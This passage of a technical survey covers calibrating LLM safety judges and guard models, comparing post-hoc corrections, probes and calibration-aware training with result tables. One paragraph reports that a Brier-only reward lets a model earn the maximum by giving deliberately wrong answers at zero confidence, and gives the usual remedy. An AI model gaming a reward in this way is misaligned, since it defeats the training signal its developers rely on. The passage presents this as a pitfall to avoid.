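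The shared bias c may be large. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, both general-purpose models and safety specialists, with varying definitions of safety. The judges could learn from new information in the prompt, but they were unlikely to change their verdicts when the definition departed from their existing idea of safety. If a judge barely responds to the definition, its answers under 16 definitions will be mostly the same, and averaging them will do little to reduce the bias.

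Using several different judges can cancel some biases that a single judge has under every wording. For example, the story format pushed Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard in opposite directions. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that panels of judges were more robust and agreed better with people, but even the best panels were sensitive to features such as apologies.

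## Correcting a judge's probabilities after the fact

A developer with an overconfident judge can keep the judge and correct its probabilities with a formula before using them as labels. Researchers call this post-hoc calibration. It adds almost nothing to the cost of running the judge, but most methods need some human-labelled responses.

Four of the five common methods change the judge's logit L in the same way:

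corrected logit = a·L + b

A slope a below 1 pulls every label towards 0.5, which can undo overconfidence. The intercept b moves all labels in the same direction, towards either "harmful" or "harmless", which can undo a lean towards one verdict.

| Method | Corrected logit | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | L / T | Labelled responses |
| Platt scaling | a·L + b | Labelled responses |
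| Contextual calibration | L minus the logit for an empty input | The judge's output on an empty input |
| Batch calibration | L minus the logit of the average probability | Unlabelled responses |
| Isotonic regression | Any function of L that never decreases | Many labelled responses |

### Temperature scaling

In temperature scaling, the developer fits one number, T, to minimize log loss on the labelled responses. Suppose a judge gives a response a logit of 4, or a probability of 0.98. Dividing the logit by T = 2.7 gives 1.48, or a probability of 0.81. Dividing it by T = 9 gives 0.44, or a probability of 0.61. If this is a pairwise label, the target for the reward gap falls from 4 to 1.48 or 0.44.

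Those are the lowest and highest temperatures that Hu fitted to the six general-purpose models in Safety-Flag. Hu fitted each temperature on a random half of the roughly 1,400 items and measured ECE on the other half. The table gives averages over 20 random splits.

| Model | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
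| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

Temperature scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but it changed no verdicts, because dividing a logit by a positive number never changes its sign. Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 85% of the harmless items. Its ECE fell because its probabilities moved closer to 0.5. At T = 9, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.56, and 0.999 becomes 0.68. A harm label of 0.68 on a harmless response does less damage in training than one of 0.999, but it is still above 0.5, so the response is still treated as harmful.

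One temperature for a mixed pool can also leave large errors on individual benchmarks, which a low pooled ECE (0.048 for OLMo after the correction) doesn't reveal. Before the correction, OLMo's ECE was 0.446 on the responses in BeaverTails but only 0.039 on Aegis. If we simplify by giving each verdict the average confidence for its benchmark, a temperature of 2.7 would lower the confidence on BeaverTails from 0.94 to about 0.74, although only half of those verdicts were right. On Aegis it would lower the confidence from about 0.7 to 0.58, although 69% were right. The correction would therefore leave an error of about 0.24 on the BeaverTails responses and increase the error on Aegis to about 0.11.

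### Adding an intercept

Correcting a judge that flags too much requires an intercept. Suppose a judge with Llama's error rates evaluates 1,000 responses, 50 of them harmful, and gives every verdict a confidence of 0.9. It flags 46 of the harmful responses and 808 of the harmless ones. Only 5.4% of its flags are right, and 2.7% of the 146 responses it passes are harmful, so the correct harm labels are 0.054 for flagged responses and 0.027 for the rest.

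No temperature produces labels close to those. The judge's verdicts are right 19% of the time, but temperature scaling can't lower the confidence in a verdict below 0.5. The best temperature is infinite, which turns every label into 0.5 even though only 5% of the responses in the set are harmful.

Platt scaling fits a slope a and an intercept b by log loss, and here a = 0.16 and b = −3.2 give exactly the right labels. The intercept moves every flag to the harmless side of 0.5. The corrected labels are calibrated, but they hardly separate the two groups because this judge's flags contain little information.

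*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) gives a real example of the same problem, although for stated confidence on factual questions rather than on harm. For Llama-3.2-3B on the PopQA question set, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 0.568 to 0.302, and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.008. Those figures would fit a model that was right about 20% of the time, since a confidence of 0.5 would still be 0.3 too high. On MMLU, where the raw ECE was 0.176, the two methods did about equally well, at 0.021 and 0.026.

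*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found temperature scaling generally ineffective for its task. It argues that there is little reason to use temperature scaling over Platt scaling, which includes it as the case where the intercept b is 0.

Temperature scaling, which fixes the offset b at 0, is the natural correction for pairwise harm labels. If the developer has already averaged the logits from both answer orders, swapping the names A and B turns the logit L into −L, so the corrected label has to change from p to 1 − p. That only happens if b is 0. Pointwise labels don't have this symmetry, so Platt scaling, which also fits b, is the natural correction for them.

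### Isotonic regression

A slope and an intercept can't fix every pattern of error. A judge might be well calibrated up to 0.8 and far too confident above it, for example. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher probability from the judge never means a lower chance of harm, and it finds the non-decreasing step function that fits the labels best. Suppose a judge uses five probabilities, with 20 labelled responses at each:

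| Judge's probability | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share harmful | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Corrected label | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The share drops between 0.70 and 0.80, so the method merges those two groups and gives both the average.

The evidence on whether this flexibility improves calibration is mixed. On mathematics questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that isotonic regression often reduced ECE the most, because it could follow curves that a single temperature can't. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, isotonic regression did worse than Platt scaling on both PopQA (0.075) and MMLU (0.078). According to *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), isotonic regression can correct errors of any monotone shape, but its results vary more from sample to sample.

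The corrected probability also needs clipping before it becomes a training label. If all 20 responses in the top group had been harmful, the corrected label would have been exactly 1, making the target reward gap infinite. Afrin and Shihab clip such a label to 0.999999, but that still sets a target gap of 13.8. A developer with 20 examples in the top group would do better to clip at about 0.95.

*ConformalGuard* (2026) points out that when a model produces only a handful of distinct scores, isotonic regression becomes a lookup table. A judge that states only 80, 90 or 95 will have at most three different corrected labels, however many examples the developer collects.

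### Corrections that need no labels

Contextual calibration removes a judge's built-in bias by dividing each verdict's probability by the probability the judge gives that verdict on an empty input, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. With two verdicts, this subtracts the empty-input logit from the original logit. Llama-Guard3 gives "safe" a probability of 98.8% on an empty conversation, which is a logit of 4.4. If it rates a response 98% likely to be safe, a logit of 4, calibration lowers the logit to −0.4, or a probability of 40%, so the guard now flags the response.

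This correction makes sense only if a good judge should be undecided about an empty conversation. Being undecided is reasonable for a word like "N/A" in a sentiment test, but an empty conversation is harmless, so 98.8% may be the right answer.

Batch calibration uses the average probability over a batch of real responses in place of the empty input. If the average probability of harm is 0.05, the method raises a response's probability from 0.05 to 0.5, or from 0.01 to 0.16. Those labels could be right if about half of the batch is harmful, but they are badly wrong if the judge's average of 0.05 was accurate.

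Liu and colleagues tried temperature scaling and both label-free methods on their nine guard models. The table shows each guard's average ECE on the four main sets of responses, ordered by how safe the guard rated an empty conversation.

| Guard model | "Safe" on empty input | Uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 29.4% | 26.1% | 24.2% | 19.0% | 23.3% |
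| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 53.1% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 22.1% |
| Llama-Guard | 73.1% | 22.7% | 19.4% | 19.1% | 20.5% |
| WildGuard | 77.7% | 18.8% | 18.3% | 20.8% | 18.6% |
| MD-Judge | 89.3% | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% | 14.6% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 91.7% | 17.8% | 14.6% | 26.5% | 19.0% |
| HarmBench-Llama | 98.8% | 28.0% | 26.2% | 38.4% | 27.6% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 98.8% | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% | 23.7% |
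| Llama-Guard2 | 99.2% | 23.2% | 20.5% | 30.2% | 23.6% |

Contextual calibration raised the error by 7 to 22 percentage points for every guard that rated an empty conversation at least 89% likely to be safe. Its effect on the other guards ranged from a clear improvement to a small loss. It did better on user prompts, where it helped five of the six guards that can judge them but raised WildGuard's ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a guard's output on a space is a poor estimate of its bias when the real input is a whole exchange.

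Batch calibration barely changed the average ECE over the nine guards, and the results for MD-Judge show why. Its ECE fell by about one percentage point on BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, where half or slightly more of the responses are harmful, but rose from 7.7% to 22.9% on WildGuardMix, where 17% of responses are harmful. Training data will usually contain an even smaller share of harmful responses, so batch calibration is risky for pointwise labels.

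### A temperature from another benchmark

Temperature scaling helped eight of the nine guards, but the average ECE fell only from 21.3% to 19.8%, a far smaller reduction than those in Safety-Flag. The most important difference is that Hu fitted and tested the temperature on the same pool of items, while Liu and colleagues fitted it on XSTest, a set of 450 user prompts, and applied it to everything else.

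MD-Judge got worse on all four sets of responses. It wasn't clearly overconfident to begin with, so a temperature that softened its labels would have made it underconfident.

The researchers also tested the explanation directly by fitting a temperature on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's own training data. The table shows ECE on WildGuardMix responses.

| Guard model | Uncorrected | T from XSTest | T from WildGuardMix |
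|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Llama-Guard2 | 12.8% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

A hundred labels of the right kind worked better than 450 of the wrong kind, but the remaining error is large. This may be partly because Liu and colleagues capped the temperature at 5, while five of Hu's six models needed a higher one. The guards' errors were also one-sided. Llama-Guard missed 67% of the harmful responses in this set and wrongly flagged under 1% of the harmless ones.

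Scaling with a single temperature also did little to reduce the differences in calibration error between the models that wrote the responses. Llama-Guard's ECE fell from 10.5% to 8.9% on responses from Llama2 and from 49.4% to 46.9% on responses from Solar. A policy's responses change during training, so a correction that fits them at the start may not fit them later.

Sometimes the judge's ranking fails too, and then no monotone correction can help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with human labels on responses that another judge had already flagged. It found that the judges' accuracy dropped towards chance when attacks and different models changed the responses, and that moving the threshold didn't restore it.

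### Does a correction hold in a new domain?

In 2026, Afrin and Shihab asked 13 judges, from TinyLlama to Claude Sonnet 4.5, to state the probability that each answer was correct, across eight domains including mathematics, summaries and code. They fitted each correction on 24 labelled answers from one domain and tested it in another, for 1,176 combinations of judge, domains and answering model. The table covers the 448 main combinations, which use eight judges of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Its last column gives the share of cases in which the correction worsened the Brier score.

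| Correction | Source of labels | Change in Brier score | ECE | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.393 | – |
| Temperature | One other domain | −0.147 | 0.281 | 13% |
| Platt | One other domain | −0.052 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Isotonic | One other domain | −0.078 | 0.349 | 33% |
| Temperature | All other domains | −0.163 | 0.271 | 17% |
| Temperature | New domain, 16 labels | −0.171 | 0.254 | 9% |
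| Platt | New domain, 16 labels | −0.136 | 0.257 | 12% |

Calibrating on sixteen labels from the new domain worked better than calibrating on any number of labels from other domains. When a developer has no labels from the new domain, temperature scaling is the safest choice, probably because these judges were overconfident in nearly every domain. A fitted intercept depends on the share of answers that were correct in the old domain, which can be very different in the new one. In a fifth of the source domains, the fitted Platt slope was so close to 0 that every answer received almost the same probability.

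Platt scaling fitted on another domain may harm better judges more. With four judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, it made 55% of cases worse and raised the average Brier score by 0.018. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the score by 0.052, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain lowered it by the same amount. Because Sonnet 4.5 is a single judge, its results are only suggestive.

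The audit also tested two ways to adapt a correction without new labels. One estimates the new share of correct answers from the judge's unlabelled scores and shifts the odds to match, which automates the correction for a change in how common harm is. It made 49% of cases worse, because the domains also differed in other ways. The other method gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones. It changed nothing, because the texts from the two domains hardly overlapped.

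Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration from unlabelled data alone. If the judge gives every response in a new domain the same probability, the true chance could be 0.25 or 0.75, and the unlabelled data would look identical. Any number a method chooses is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases.

Labels are better used to fit a new correction than to check whether the old one still works. In the audit, a change in accuracy between domains predicted failure only weakly, with a correlation of 0.25 that fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. A formal test for failure detected only 13% of bad corrections, even with 1,024 labels.

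These judges graded correctness, not harm. Each test had only 24 answers, so the ECE figures are noisy and probably too high. Temperature scaling on 16 new labels kept its advantage with a different answering model, making only 5% of cases worse.

### CalibFormer

*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) presents CalibFormer, a calibrator intended to work without being refitted for every judge and task. It is a small network of 0.61 million parameters, trained once on the outputs of three language models on ten classification tasks.

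CalibFormer uses the solved examples in the prompt as a small test set. The language model predicts each example's label before the true label appears, and these predictions show how confident the model was and how often it was right. CalibFormer uses these results and the model's confidence on the new case to predict the probability that the new verdict is correct. A final step sets the temperature so that the verdict has exactly this probability.

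The table shows smoothed ECE on two safety tasks with randomly chosen examples. WildGuard here refers to a set of harmful and harmless texts, and WikiToxic is a set of toxic and ordinary comments. CalibFormer's training data did not include these models or datasets, although its training tasks included toxicity detection.

| Model and task | Uncorrected | Temperature from the examples | CalibFormer |
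|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, WildGuard | 46.5% | 8.1% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, WildGuard | 16.3% | 11.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, WildGuard | 25.3% | 10.4% | 5.4% |
| Phi-4-mini, WikiToxic | 19.9% | 12.6% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, WikiToxic | 10.4% | 7.0% | 3.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, WikiToxic | 15.2% | 6.6% | 5.9% |

Much of the improvement comes from using the examples at all, since fitting a plain temperature to them already removes most of the error for Phi-4-mini on WildGuard. CalibFormer usually improves on that, and did so on average for every model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested only on tasks unrelated to safety, it lowered average ECE from 12.2% to 4.5%. When a model was already well calibrated, CalibFormer occasionally made its calibration slightly worse.

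CalibFormer still needs labelled examples from the new task, so it transfers the method of correction rather than the correction itself. It also can't fix a judge's bias toward "safe" or "unsafe", because its inputs record how confident each verdict was and whether it was right, but not which verdict it was. If a judge's "unsafe" verdicts are right half the time and its "safe" verdicts are nearly always right, CalibFormer can't treat the two differently. Its final temperature can't change a verdict either.

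No correction yet works across different tasks or definitions. *Quantiles, Not Points* (November 2026) fits a separate function for each task and lists a joint fit as an open problem.

### How many labels, and which responses

A temperature can be useful with as few as 16 labels, and 100 is a more comfortable number. More flexible corrections need more. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, combined the votes of many judges and corrected the result with beta calibration, which has three parameters:

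corrected logit = a·ln p + b·ln(1−p) + c

Platt scaling is beta calibration with b = −a. Beta calibration began to work at about 30 labels, and 75 were enough to reach a log loss of 0.01 on RewardBench with all 104 judges.

The second figure may be too optimistic. On another dataset, JudgeBench, the judges' combined verdict was right on 74% of pairs before the correction, but the log loss afterwards was 0.016, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.98 for the right answer. Rescaling shouldn't produce a loss that low on shuffled pairs. A correction with an intercept could, if the better response nearly always had the same label in the data. *DIAL* (2026), which calibrates panels of judges to human preferences, uses between 60 and 300 human comparisons per dataset in one of its experiments.

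Pointwise harm labels need more because harm is rare. If n labelled responses all have the same chance of harm p, the standard error of a fitted intercept is about

1 / √(n·p(1−p))

With 100 labels, the standard error in log-odds is 0.20 when half of the responses are harmful and 0.46 when 5% are. In the second case, the right value for a corrected label of 0.05 could easily be between 0.02 and 0.11. With 1,000 labels, that range narrows to 0.04–0.07.

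A developer who can label only a few responses should choose them according to the judge's probability. Suppose the judge flags 500 of 10,000 responses. A random sample of 200 would contain about ten flagged responses, so it is better to label 100 flagged and 100 passed responses. This doesn't bias the correction if its functional form is right, because the correction estimates the chance of harm at each judge probability, and the sampling only changes how often each probability occurs. To measure overall ECE, the developer has to count each labeled flagged response five times and each labeled passed response 95 times.

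Collecting equal numbers of truly harmful and harmless responses biases the correction. If 5% of the real responses are harmful, the intercept will be too high by 2.94, the same shift that affects a balanced test set.

The responses should come from the policy that the developer is about to train, and they should include difficult cases. When Liu and colleagues had the guards judge GPT-4's responses to attacks, all nine guards had an ECE of 0, because the attacks had failed and the responses were clear refusals. A correction fitted on such responses would change nothing. The labelled cases should also include those the judge scores near 0 or 1, not only those near 0.5, because errors there distort a reward model most. *Metric Match* (2026) uses labels from several models to choose the texts that people should annotate, but it does so to estimate how well a judge agrees with people, not to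 correct the judge's probabilities.

Some labels have to be kept out of fitting the correction. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) divides the budget into labels for selecting judges, labels for fitting the correction, and labels for choosing between the candidates. The more prompts, judges and formulas a developer compares, the more labels are needed to choose between them, because with a small sample the best-scoring candidate may have won by chance. With 300 labels, fitting one temperature on 100 and checking it on the other 200 is probably better than comparing a dozen corrections on all 300.

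## Training judges and probes to give calibrated probabilities

Correcting a judge's probabilities after it outputs them leaves its ranking of cases mostly unchanged. A developer who controls the judge's weights can instead train it to give better probabilities, which can also improve the ranking. This takes more labels, and the result depends on the training objective.

### Rewards that favour the true probability

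Giving a judge a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one pushes it towards certainty. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related problem, in which reinforcement learning produced confidence values in two separate clusters. Averaging several sampled scores reduced the clustering.

A reward based on a proper scoring rule doesn't have this flaw. Suppose a judge writes a probability p that a response is harmful. One rater then votes, and Y is 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "harmless". The Brier reward is 1 − (p − Y)². If a share p* of raters would vote "harmful", the expected reward is

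1 − p*(1 − p)² − (1 − p*)p²
= 1 − p*(1 − p*) − (p − p*)²

The judge's answer affects only the last term, which is zero when p = p*. If p* is 0.7, then on average an answer of 0.7 scores 0.79, an answer of 0.5 scores 0.75 and an answer of 1 scores 0.70.

One vote per response is enough to train calibrated probabilities, because the votes average out over responses that look alike to the judge. But a judge that memorised each training label would score best by answering 0 or 1 every time, so it's safer to go through the data only once or twice.

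For a judge that answers with a verdict token, a small change to the plain reward has the same effect. *SanSi* (2026), which trains a model to choose among fixed options, subtracts the probability that the model gave to its answer from the reward. With a probability of 0.9, the reward is 0.1 if the answer is right and −0.9 if it is wrong. On the 100 look-alike questions where (A) is right in 70, a model that gives (A) a probability of q gets an average reward of 0.7 − q for answering (A) and q − 0.7 for answering (B). Both are zero at q = 0.7, so training stops pushing the model towards certainty at that point.

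A Brier reward can backfire if the model also chooses the answer that its confidence refers to. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 then earns the maximum. In one comparison in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), training on the Brier score alone cut accuracy from 45% to 0%, with a nearly perfect ECE of 0.005. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which adds a point for being right:

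reward = C − (q − C)²

Here C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A wrong answer with confidence 0 now earns 0, while a right answer with confidence 1 earns 1. In the same comparison, this kind of reward raised accuracy to 63% with an ECE of 0.042. The plain Brier reward is safe for a judge that reports only the probability of harm, because that judge has no answer to choose.

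### Ten labels per prompt or ten times as many prompts

Li, Li and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B to write the probability that response B is better than response A. They spent the same budget of 50,000 votes in two ways:

- For supervised training they used 5,000 prompts with ten votes each, and the judge learned to write the vote share.
- For reinforcement learning they used 50,000 prompts with one vote each, and the judge earned a Brier reward or a logarithmic one.

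The table shows results on 1,000 other prompts with ten votes each. The squared error is the average squared distance from the vote share, and agreement is measured against the majority vote.

| Method | Gemma: squared error | ECE | Agreement | Qwen: squared error | ECE | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, untrained | 0.116 | 0.129 | 80.7% | 0.178 | 0.210 | 73.8% |
| The same after temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 80.7% | 0.117 | 0.153 | 74.0% |
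| Supervised | 0.097 | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.114 | 0.134 | 82.6% |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 0.103 | 0.111 | 82.1% | 0.103 | 0.110 | 81.2% |
| Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.088 | 87.1% | 0.089 | 0.102 | 85.8% |
| Logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 0.114 | 85.5% | 0.119 | 0.147 | 82.4% |

The Brier reward gave the lowest squared error and the highest agreement for both models. The researchers suggest that the logarithmic reward made training less stable. They limited its probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, but the penalty for a confident mistake could still reach 6.9, compared with at most 1 under the Brier reward.

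The researchers credit the greater variety of prompts for the advantage over supervised training, but the two methods also differ in their loss. When the vote share is 0.7, supervised training penalises both 0.6 and 0.1 as wrong text, while a Brier reward hardly penalises 0.6. A follow-up on Qwen helped separate the two explanations by using the Brier reward on the 5,000 prompts with vote shares. The judge did worse than with 50,000 single votes, so variety does matter.

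Temperature scaling fits only one number, yet it achieved 81% of the reduction in squared error that training with the Brier reward achieved for Gemma, and 68% for Qwen. It also had a slightly lower ECE for Gemma, 0.083 against 0.088. That difference means little because the researchers measured ECE against majority labels and left out ties. That method penalises a judge for matching a divided vote. Training's clearest advantage is that it improves the verdicts, which temperature scaling barely changes.

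The probabilities are still rough. A squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.28, and noise from having only ten votes accounts for at most 0.025 of the 0.076.

Training with the Brier reward also reduced order bias. With untrained token probabilities, Gemma preferred the same response in both orders on 79.6% of pairs and Qwen on 65.3%. After training, these rates rose to 89.3% and 90.1%. The training data contained every pair in both orders, which probably explains much of the improvement. Swapping the order still changed the trained judges' probability for the same response by about 0.10 on average, so running both orders is still worthwhile.

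The main limitation is that the training votes were also simulated by Gemini-2.5-Flash and covered general instructions, so the judges may not predict how people split on harm. Gemini voted as seven personas, and the everyday user had four times the weight of each of the others, so only about one vote in ten came from the safety advocate.

Results were more encouraging on about 1,000 pairs with three human votes each, where the Brier-trained Gemma agreed with the human majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. But the researchers gave no result for the untrained Gemma on these pairs. They also gave no calibration figure, so the test doesn't show that the probabilities match human disagreement.

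### Reading confidence from the judge's activations

A developer can also leave the judge unchanged and train a small model to read its internal activations, the numbers that it computes while processing text. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, did this at Meta with linear probes. The judge reasons, mentions any doubts and gives its verdict. The probe then takes the activations h at the last token, from a layer near the middle of the judge, and computes

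confidence = w·h + b

limited to between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted the weights w and the constant b by minimising the Brier score on 4,000 comparisons, with a label of 1 if the judge's verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Half of the comparisons had checkable answers, and the other half had human preferences.

The table shows ECE for two of the judges. The first two test sets come from the same source as the training data, and the other two are new to the probe.

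| Test set | Llama 70B: stated | Ten samples | Probe | Qwen 32B: stated | Ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| Human preferences | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe usually did best, and it needs one run of the judge instead of ten. It did worst on RewardBench, the easiest of the four sets, because it was underconfident there. Qwen was right on about 94% of those pairs, so an ECE of 0.106 implies an average confidence of roughly 0.83. A pairwise label of 0.83 corresponds to a reward gap of 1.6, compared with 2.8 for a label of 0.94.

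Radharapu and colleagues see this caution as an advantage in safety-critical uses, but it may simply reflect the harder training data, on which Qwen was right much less often. It would be a drawback for harm labels, since many responses are clear refusals or violations and should get labels near 0 or 1. RewardBench includes some safety pairs, but the study doesn't report results for them separately.

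The choice of loss also affects calibration. With log loss instead of the Brier score, the Llama 70B probe's ECE rose from 0.037 to 0.164 on human preferences but fell from 0.120 to 0.065 on RewardBench. Both losses are proper, so in theory the true probability minimises the expected value of each. But this judge has more activations per layer than the probe had training examples, so a probe can separate those examples almost perfectly, and log loss then keeps decreasing as the outputs become more extreme.

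The comparison with prompting is also somewhat unfair, because the probe used 4,000 labels while the stated confidences and sampled verdicts were left uncorrected. On JudgeBench the probe ranked verdicts about as well as stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.58 for both on Llama 70B and 0.71 against 0.69 on Qwen 32B, so a simple correction of the stated confidence might have removed much of the difference in ECE. Both the probe and stated confidence ranked verdicts better than the judges' token probabilities, which had an AUROC of 0.51 when the judges reasoned before giving a verdict.

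### Training the number that a model states

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trained models to state better confidence without reinforcement learning. The model answers a question and then gives a confidence from 0 to 100. Just before it writes the number, it has a probability q_i for each possible number i, and the training loss is

q_0·(y − 0)² + q_1·(y − 0.01)² + … + q_100·(y − 1)²

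where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of writing 90 and a 40% chance of writing 50. The loss is 0.11 if the answer is right and 0.59 if it is wrong. The average loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its real chance of being right. Unlike ordinary supervised training on text, this loss treats 60 as a smaller mistake than 10 when the right number is 70.

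Training used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining several facts, and took four minutes on four graphics processors. Xiao, Hou and colleagues used a similar number, 3,000, to restore calibration in preference-trained models. The table shows ECE on HotpotQA and the average ECE over four other question sets.

| Model | HotpotQA, before | After | Other sets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
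| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.226 | 0.125 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.254 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.380 | 0.210 |

The improvement carried over to new questions, but unevenly. Qwen remained badly overconfident, and its ECE on school mathematics stayed at 0.130. The training also improved the ranking, raising Llama's average AUROC over all five sets from 0.59 to 0.67.

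Li, Wu and colleagues also trained Llama to state a confidence in GPT-4o's answers. Llama's stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. A developer who uses a closed model as a judge could try the same with the judge's verdicts. However, the study used factual and reasoning questions, and nobody seems to have tried ConfTuner on judgments of harm.

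### Data, access and new domains

The methods differ widely in what they need:

| Method | Labels used | Access needed | Result on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 16 to a few hundred | Token probabilities or stated confidence | Often helps, but works best after refitting |
| Linear probe | 4,000 | Internal activations | Better than prompting on JudgeBench, underconfident on RewardBench |
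| ConfTuner | 2,000 | Weights | Lower average ECE, with little gain on some sets |
| Brier reward | 50,000 | Weights | Good agreement with human verdicts, calibration unknown |

A probe may also need refitting whenever the developer retrains the judge, because the activations change.

A trained judge can still need a correction in a new domain, but its correction may carry over better than one fitted to ordinary token probabilities. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested this with a model from their company, FuturixAI, whose trained output layer computes a probability for each option from the last activations. They compared it with the token probabilities of the model it was built on. They fitted Platt scaling to each on mathematics answers and applied it to four other domains. In all four, the correction lowered ECE for the trained layer and raised it for the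 token probabilities. On instruction-following tasks, ECE fell from 0.086 to 0.075 for the trained layer and rose from 0.199 to 0.300 for the token probabilities.

The trained layer's correction did not transfer fully to new data. On code, its ECE was 0.142 with the correction fitted on mathematics and 0.090 after refitting on 100 code labels. On mathematics problems much harder than those used for the fit, it gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. A harm judge could similarly overestimate the probability of harm when a policy's responses become much safer than those in the labelled sample.

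For most developers, it makes sense to try fitting a temperature first. If the judge ranks examples poorly, a probe or ConfTuner is a reasonable next step, since either needs far fewer labels than reinforcement learning did in these experiments. Developers can then fit a new temperature to the resulting probabilities.

### Training on human harm labels

No published study appears to train a language-model judge to match how people split on whether AI responses are harmful. Jev, the judge with a calibration gap of 1.4 percentage points on a harm test set, may come closest. According to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), Jev's developer, TypeSafe, describes its training as reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions but hasn't published the details.

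Training a guard model on safety labels doesn't guarantee calibrated probabilities on new data. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Llama Guard 4 had an average log loss of 1.69 on benchmarks outside its training data, worse than the 0.69 from always answering 0.5.

Other work uses real human votes, but not on harm. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to match the split of human votes on sentence pairs, summaries and chatbot answers. Their loss combines the KL divergence from the vote shares with an ordinary loss on the majority label. During training, they also shifted the vote shares slightly in the least favourable direction to keep the judge from fitting the noise from a handful of raters. The resulting judges matched people's judgments better than judges trained on majority labels alone.

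The closest evidence on harm comes from a small text classifier. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) used it to predict how five raters would split on whether a bullying comment on Instagram was mild, moderate or severe. The raters were unanimous on only 4% of the 9,553 comments. The table gives the Brier score against the share of raters who chose each severity. Even a perfect model would score about 0.069 rather than 0, because five raters are a small sample.

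| Method | Brier score | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.182 | 50% |
| The same, with a 12-parameter correction fitted to rater shares | 0.144 | 67% |
| Trained on rater shares, with the 12-parameter correction | 0.137 | 70% |

Training on rater shares without correction scored 0.155, worse than correcting the ordinary classifier. The correction worked as well with one label per comment as with five, which fits the result from Li, Li and colleagues that a developer can learn vote shares from single votes. On two other datasets, about irony and abuse, the larger correction was no better than temperature scaling.

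The fit was worst on the comments where all five raters agreed. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for sexist comments in Arabic, where training on soft labels improved the fit on contested comments and worsened it on unanimous ones. The classifiers in both studies were also poor at picking out the contested comments. In the bullying study, their uncertainty identified these comments with an AUROC of only 0.54. A judge with the same weakness would give labels that look right on average but don't identify the close calls. A large language model might do better than these classifiers because it can use more of the context.

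A developer can use DICES to test whether the judge's probabilities match the raters' split. Aroyo and colleagues kept the answers to each safety question in the dataset, so the developer can compute that split from only the questions about harmful content. DICES is less suited to training because its many ratings cover so few conversations. For new training labels, the developer would probably do better to pay for one rating on each of tens of thousands of responses.

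## What miscalibrated labels teach the reward model and the policy

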